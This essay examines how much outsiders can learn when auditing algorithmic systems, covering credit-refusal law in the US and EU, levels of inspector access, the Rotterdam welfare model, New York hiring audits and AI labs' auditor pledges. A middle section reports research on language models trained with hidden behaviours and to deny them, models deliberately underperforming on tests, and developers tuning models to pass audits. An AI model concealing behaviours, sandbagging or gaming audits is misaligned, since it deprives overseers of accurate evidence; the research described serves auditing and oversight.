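In August 2025, federal judicial rule-makers published for comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would cover machine-generated evidence in general. If a party offered a program's output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the same reliability tests as an expert's testimony, including sufficient data and a sound method. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. It would not give the other side a right to the code, but those tests might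 be harder to pass if the company behind the program refused to show how it works.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used a computer to decide. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, stressed in 2022 that there is no exception for models too complex for the lender to understand.

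The regulation avoids most disputes about secrecy because it requires little disclosure. Under its official commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short or explaining why the factor counts. But the lender must name the real reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers, as some invented figures show:

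| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on payment record and 5 on credit history, so payment record comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 13 and 20, and credit history comes first. Both letters would be lawful, and the applicant would not learn which comparison the lender had made. (SHAP values depend on the choice of baseline for the same reason.)

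If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. If the report includes someone else's late payment by mistake, these rights may help the applicant more than a fuller explanation of the model would.

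### What the refused applicant could obtain

Assume that the invented lender does its own scoring and that its software automatically refused the applicant over a late payment and a short credit history. The applicant's position under each law would be roughly this:

| Law | When it would help | What the applicant could learn | What the lender could keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | After the automated refusal, on request | How the lender used the two facts and weighed them against each other | The full formula and each step, plus details that a court or authority agrees to protect |
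| Consumer Credit Directive | After any assessment that involved automated processing, on request | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision, with a human review | Unsettled, though the GDPR cases are the likely guide |
| AI Act, Article 86 | If no other EU law gives the same right | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled |
| Spanish transparency law | If the state owned the lender | Possibly the source code | Parts whose release would do enough harm |
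| US credit rules | After any refusal | "Late payment" and "length of credit history" | The weights, the threshold and why the factors count |

An American applicant gets less information than a European one but has to prove less to get it. In Europe the applicant may have to establish that the refusal was automated, or that a score was decisive, before learning anything about the weights. The new directive should remove much of that burden for ordinary consumer loans. However, it makes the lender responsible for the explanation, and a lender that bought its score from a bureau may know little about how the bureau produced it. The applicant may then need to send a second request to the bureau under the GDPR.

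The Dresden court must now decide how exactly the weights must be explained. This may be simple for a score that is a sum of points. In the invented lender's model, though, a late payment has no single weight, because it counts against the applicant more when their credit history is short. The lender could avoid the problem by saying that it would have approved the applicant without the late payment. The EU court's 2025 judgment suggests that this might be enough, but the German court's demand for the weighting of each type of data suggests that it might not.

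The invented lender's model is so small that a full account of how the two facts interact would reveal the whole model. The lender would have a real secret to protect and the applicant a real need to know, and neither the German nor the EU judgment settles which should prevail in a case like this.

None of these judgments deals with a lender that cannot explain its model even to a judge. The European cases concern companies that knew how their scores worked but did not want to disclose this. If a lender used a large neural network and could give only an approximate explanation, a court would have to decide whether that explanation describes the procedure "actually" applied. If it does not, the lender cannot meet its duty with that model, and the ruling would in effect ban the model's use for such decisions. Rudin would welcome this result, but the EU court has not said that its ruling has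 this effect.

If the authority or court in a trade secret dispute releases nothing, the applicant also has to rely on officials to understand the model and notice anything wrong with it.

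## What outside inspectors can learn

An official who examines the lender's model on behalf of a refused applicant can find only the faults their access reveals. A public document, a login and a copy of the model's parameters (also called weights) would each show different things. Inspectors may be regulators, journalists, researchers or the lender's paid auditors, and few get everything they ask for.

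### Five levels of access

| Access | What an inspector could establish about the lender | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which facts the lender says it uses, and how accurate it says the model is | Whether either statement is true |
| Queries | The score for any record the inspector submits | Whether applicants' real records are correct, and how common each type is |
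| Internal records and staff | What the lender knew about the model's faults, and when its staff overrule the score | What the model computes, if the staff have misunderstood it |
| Training data | Whose records the model learned from, and mistakes in them | Which of many possible models the training produced |
| Weights | Every step of the calculation, and how further training would change the model | Why the lender set the threshold at 45 |

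An inspector could learn the invented lender's whole points table from four queries, and seeing the weights would add nothing about what the model computes. A model that takes 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible inputs, and a language model accepts any text, so an inspector can try only a tiny fraction of either model's inputs.

Queries also test only the version of the model that the lender connected. To find out whether last year's refusals came from the same version, the inspector needs the lender's records of those decisions and can rerun a sample. Queries sent straight to the model miss any rules applied outside it, such as software that turns away certain postcodes before calculating a score.

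Internal records can show what a company knew. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook. Around 2017, its news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021.

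Training data is limited evidence of how a model behaves, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. An inspector who finds few borrowers under 25 in the lender's data has good reason to test how the model treats young applicants, but has not shown that it treats them badly.

### When the company writes the account

An inspector limited to published documents depends on whoever wrote them. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that the debate about AI has changed the meaning of transparency. It used to mean disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents or data themselves. Now it often means communication, in which the company keeps the material and gives an account of it. The company chooses what goes into the account, and outsiders cannot check it.

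Busuioc and colleagues fear that once an explanation counts as transparency, disclosure will look unnecessary and secrecy will become normal. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm for checking childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told parents who challenged it that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

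The objection is strong when nobody can test the explanation. The lender could truthfully blame the late payment, or could choose a SHAP baseline that blames only the short credit history, and the applicant could not contest the choice. The objection is weaker if an inspector can run the model, since a few hundred queries would expose a lender whose letters were false. Busuioc and colleagues would still not be satisfied with an inspector who works in secret, because they want journalists, campaigners and parliaments to be able to ask questions too. They accept that raw documents are harder to read than a summary, and that disclosure achieves little unless someone uses the information and can impose consequences.

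The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the makers of large AI models disclose. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing where its training data came from or how much computing power it used.

| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
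| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after people start to use their models. The average score has fallen since 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers made many indicators more demanding and the list of companies changed. Even so, 40 is low for information that companies could publish without releasing their models' weights. A high score doesn't guarantee a good model, since a company can earn a point for describing a test even if the test was poor.

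### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that inspectors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss important faults. The simplest reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. If a fault affects one input in a million, an inspector who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need around three million for a 95% chance. Inspectors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without correcting the fault.

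An inspector who has the model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small change to an input would move the output most, then make that change and repeat until the model fails. They can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues also think the weights can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries rarely can. For example, an inspector might worry that a language model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no method can detect from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers in this way. However, the inspector may have found no trace because the methods were inadequate.

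They want inspectors to have internal documents, code and data as well. To address the common worry about leaks, they suggest that inspectors could run their analyses through software that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site. Contracts and professional rules would bind the inspectors, as they do financial auditors.

Cen and Alur defend queries as the minimum access every auditor should have. Queries provide evidence about the actual system and expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on different models. They agree that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues mainly over how often an auditor needs more than queries.

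### Tests of the claim

Researchers have begun to test this by planting faults in models and seeing who finds them. Queries have worked very well on small models that use tables of data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each. One flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group of patients, for example from 50% to 27%. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could do calculations and see the models' predictions but not their weights.

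The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but small. About 15% described something they could not find in the model at all. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. A regulator who relied on such a list would have to check each item by running the model.

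When Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of two of the neural networks, its description of them was barely more accurate than with queries alone. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for networks trained on simulated patients. The training records for one network left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. The auditor found the affected group in all six runs in which it could do calculations, and seeing the weights made no difference.

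These results are encouraging for anyone inspecting a lender, whose model is probably more like the stroke models than like a chatbot. But the planted flaws in the stroke models were large, and the auditor's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. A simple program written to look for those three kinds found all 24. Nobody knows how well the auditor or the program would detect a fault that its designers had not thought of.

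Language models are a harder test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models a hidden behaviour, such as praising everything that researchers from one company showed it, and trained the model not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made up to ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0%, its best result, using a tool that gave the model many varied openings of text to continue.

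Tools that used the models' internals helped less. On the group of models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. One such tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. These results come from one fairly small AI investigator, and a skilled person might use the tools better. The best tools also required making a model continue raw text, which an ordinary customer with only a chat window often cannot do.

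Other experiments suggest that inspectors learn more with deeper access. In a 2025 contest described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data. In another experiment, querying models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a model that concealed its knowledge of the user's gender, although that knowledge was clear from its internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that slightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples could expose a hidden behaviour even when the inspector did not know what triggered it. The paper does not yet compare the method with others.

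Casper and colleagues' claim therefore looks right for some faults in language models but unproven for the models most lenders use. Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise on their own.

### What European regulators can demand

For a high-risk system such as credit scoring, Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act entitles the national authority to full access to the provider's documentation and the data used for training and testing, as far as the authority needs them for its work. For a bank, this authority is normally the financial supervisor.

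The authority can also get the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has either exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Requiring tests first makes sense as a way to limit leaks. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying the EU in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

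Google had a point about code, since the code of a trained system contains few of the reasons for its decisions. The weights matter more, but Article 74 does not mention them. Another part of the Act expressly gives the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems access to a trained model's "relevant parameters" as a last resort. A provider could argue that lawmakers would have used the same words in Article 74 if they had meant to give the authority the same access. The authority could reply that its general powers over products, which extend to embedded software, also cover the weights.

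Article 78 requires officials to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also request documentation, and can ask for a technical test of the system if the documents don't settle whether someone's rights have been violated. But neither they nor the financial supervisor can simply pass the file to the refused applicant. The public may therefore see very little of what insiders see, which is close to what Busuioc and colleagues feared when they criticised the draft Act.

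These powers have had little to apply to so far. The EU postponed the main duties for credit scoring to December 2027, so a supervisor cannot yet demand source code to check that a lender complies with them. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2026. When documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model by querying it or examining its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do this.

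### The Rotterdam welfare model

Journalists have sometimes obtained more than regulators usually ask for. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent a long time requesting records about such systems from governments across Europe. Rotterdam eventually released the model, and the reporters also obtained the data behind it. They published the results with the magazine *Wired* in March 2023.

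The model combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. The city had trained it on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated. With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change one fact about an invented person and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. The reporters could also compare the invented person's score with the real distribution of scores to see whether a change would put someone in the group most likely to be investigated.

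The reporters learned different things from different levels of access. Queries alone would have been enough to discover the effect of speaking poor Dutch. The reporters needed the list of inputs and the data to learn that the model relied on caseworkers' impressions. These also showed that for certain fields the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so a compliment counted the same as a complaint. Experts whom the reporters consulted said that internal performance figures suggested the model did little better than choosing people at random.

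Even with all this access, the reporters could not learn from the weights how investigators had treated the people the model selected, so they also interviewed welfare recipients. Nor does a high score for single mothers by itself show that the model was wrong about them. To establish that, the reporters would have needed a fair sample of people whom the city had investigated regardless of their scores.

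Rotterdam had already stopped using the model after its own court of audit, an independent body that examines the city's spending, warned that the results could be biased. The journalists could explain the fault to the public, but they did not have to persuade the city to act. Rotterdam was also unusually open. If it had refused the reporters' requests, as other authorities did, they would have had only documents and guesses to work from.

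### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to make inspection routine with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women:

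impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Auditors normally work from records of past candidates rather than querying the tool themselves. Cen and Alur note that the rules let auditors use test data only when there are too few past records, and forbid them to infer a candidate's race or sex if the candidate did not state it. An auditor may therefore have to leave out many candidates. The audit also doesn't show why the tool favors one group, or whether it picks employees well.

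In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A job applicant cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

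The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline to report a problem with such a tool, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

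Both groups examined much the same public material, so access to weights or source code does not explain the difference between one violation and 17. The city relied on complaints, and candidates cannot complain about software if they do not know it rejected them. A regulator with the right to see everything would have the same problem if it waited for complaints.

### Auditors the companies hire themselves

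SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable AI models, have each promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The White House announced this on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promise adds dates to an accord that the companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

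Neither the accord as Mascellino describes it nor the December announcement specifies what the auditors may see. They might get the weights, interviews with staff, or only documents the company selects. Nothing requires the companies to publish the findings, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there is a standard to audit against.

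An auditor assessing a company's controls needs access to its internal records and staff more than to its models' weights. The auditor might confirm that the company reviews every alarm from its monitoring software within a day, but this would not show whether the software raises an alarm when it should. To test that, the auditor would need the company's cooperation to deliberately make a model misbehave and see whether the software raises an alarm.

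Another weakness is that the audited company pays the auditor and can replace one it finds too strict, as the auditor knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes several levels of assurance for audits of this kind, has an appendix on the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives to it. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but in the United States they answer to a public oversight board, and the accord includes nothing similar.

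The promise would be worth more if each company published its auditor's name, the kinds of access it granted and any requests it refused. None of this would reveal a trade secret. Casper and colleagues also conclude that people need to know what access an auditor had before they can interpret the result.

### Comparing shallow and deep access

Outside evaluators have had few chances to test deep access on the models where it might matter most. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), deep access had proved most useful for finding harmful behaviour in models whose weights are public, but by January no outside evaluators had piloted it on a closed model.

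A company could allow a fair comparison of different kinds of access without giving up its secrets. It would prepare 60 copies of a model, plant a different fault in each of 40 and leave the other 20 unchanged. Some faults would appear only in rare circumstances, and nobody would tell the inspectors what kinds to expect. One team would examine every copy using only queries. A second, equally skilled team would have the same number of hours but also the weights, and further teams could have the training data or internal records. Each team would have to describe an input on which the model fails, so that a referee could check it by running the model.

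Suppose the results for the 40 faulty copies were these:

| | Found with the weights | Missed with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Found with queries** | 18 | 2 |
| **Missed with queries** | 12 | 8 |

The team with the weights found 30 faults and the team with queries found 20. The comparison depends on the faults that only one team found, which were 12 for the team with the weights and 2 for the team with queries. If the two kinds of access were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 such experiments. The referee would also count the faults each team reported in the 20 sound copies, because a team can find more real faults just by reporting more suspected ones.

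Real audits could provide similar evidence. Whenever an inspector with access to the weights finds a fault, a colleague who has not been told about it could spend the same amount of time testing the system with queries alone. If the colleagues usually find the fault too, regulators should seek more queries and more staff rather than access to weights. If they usually miss it, the conditions that Article 74 places on deeper access could delay the discovery of serious faults, because an authority must first exhaust the tests that are less likely to find them.
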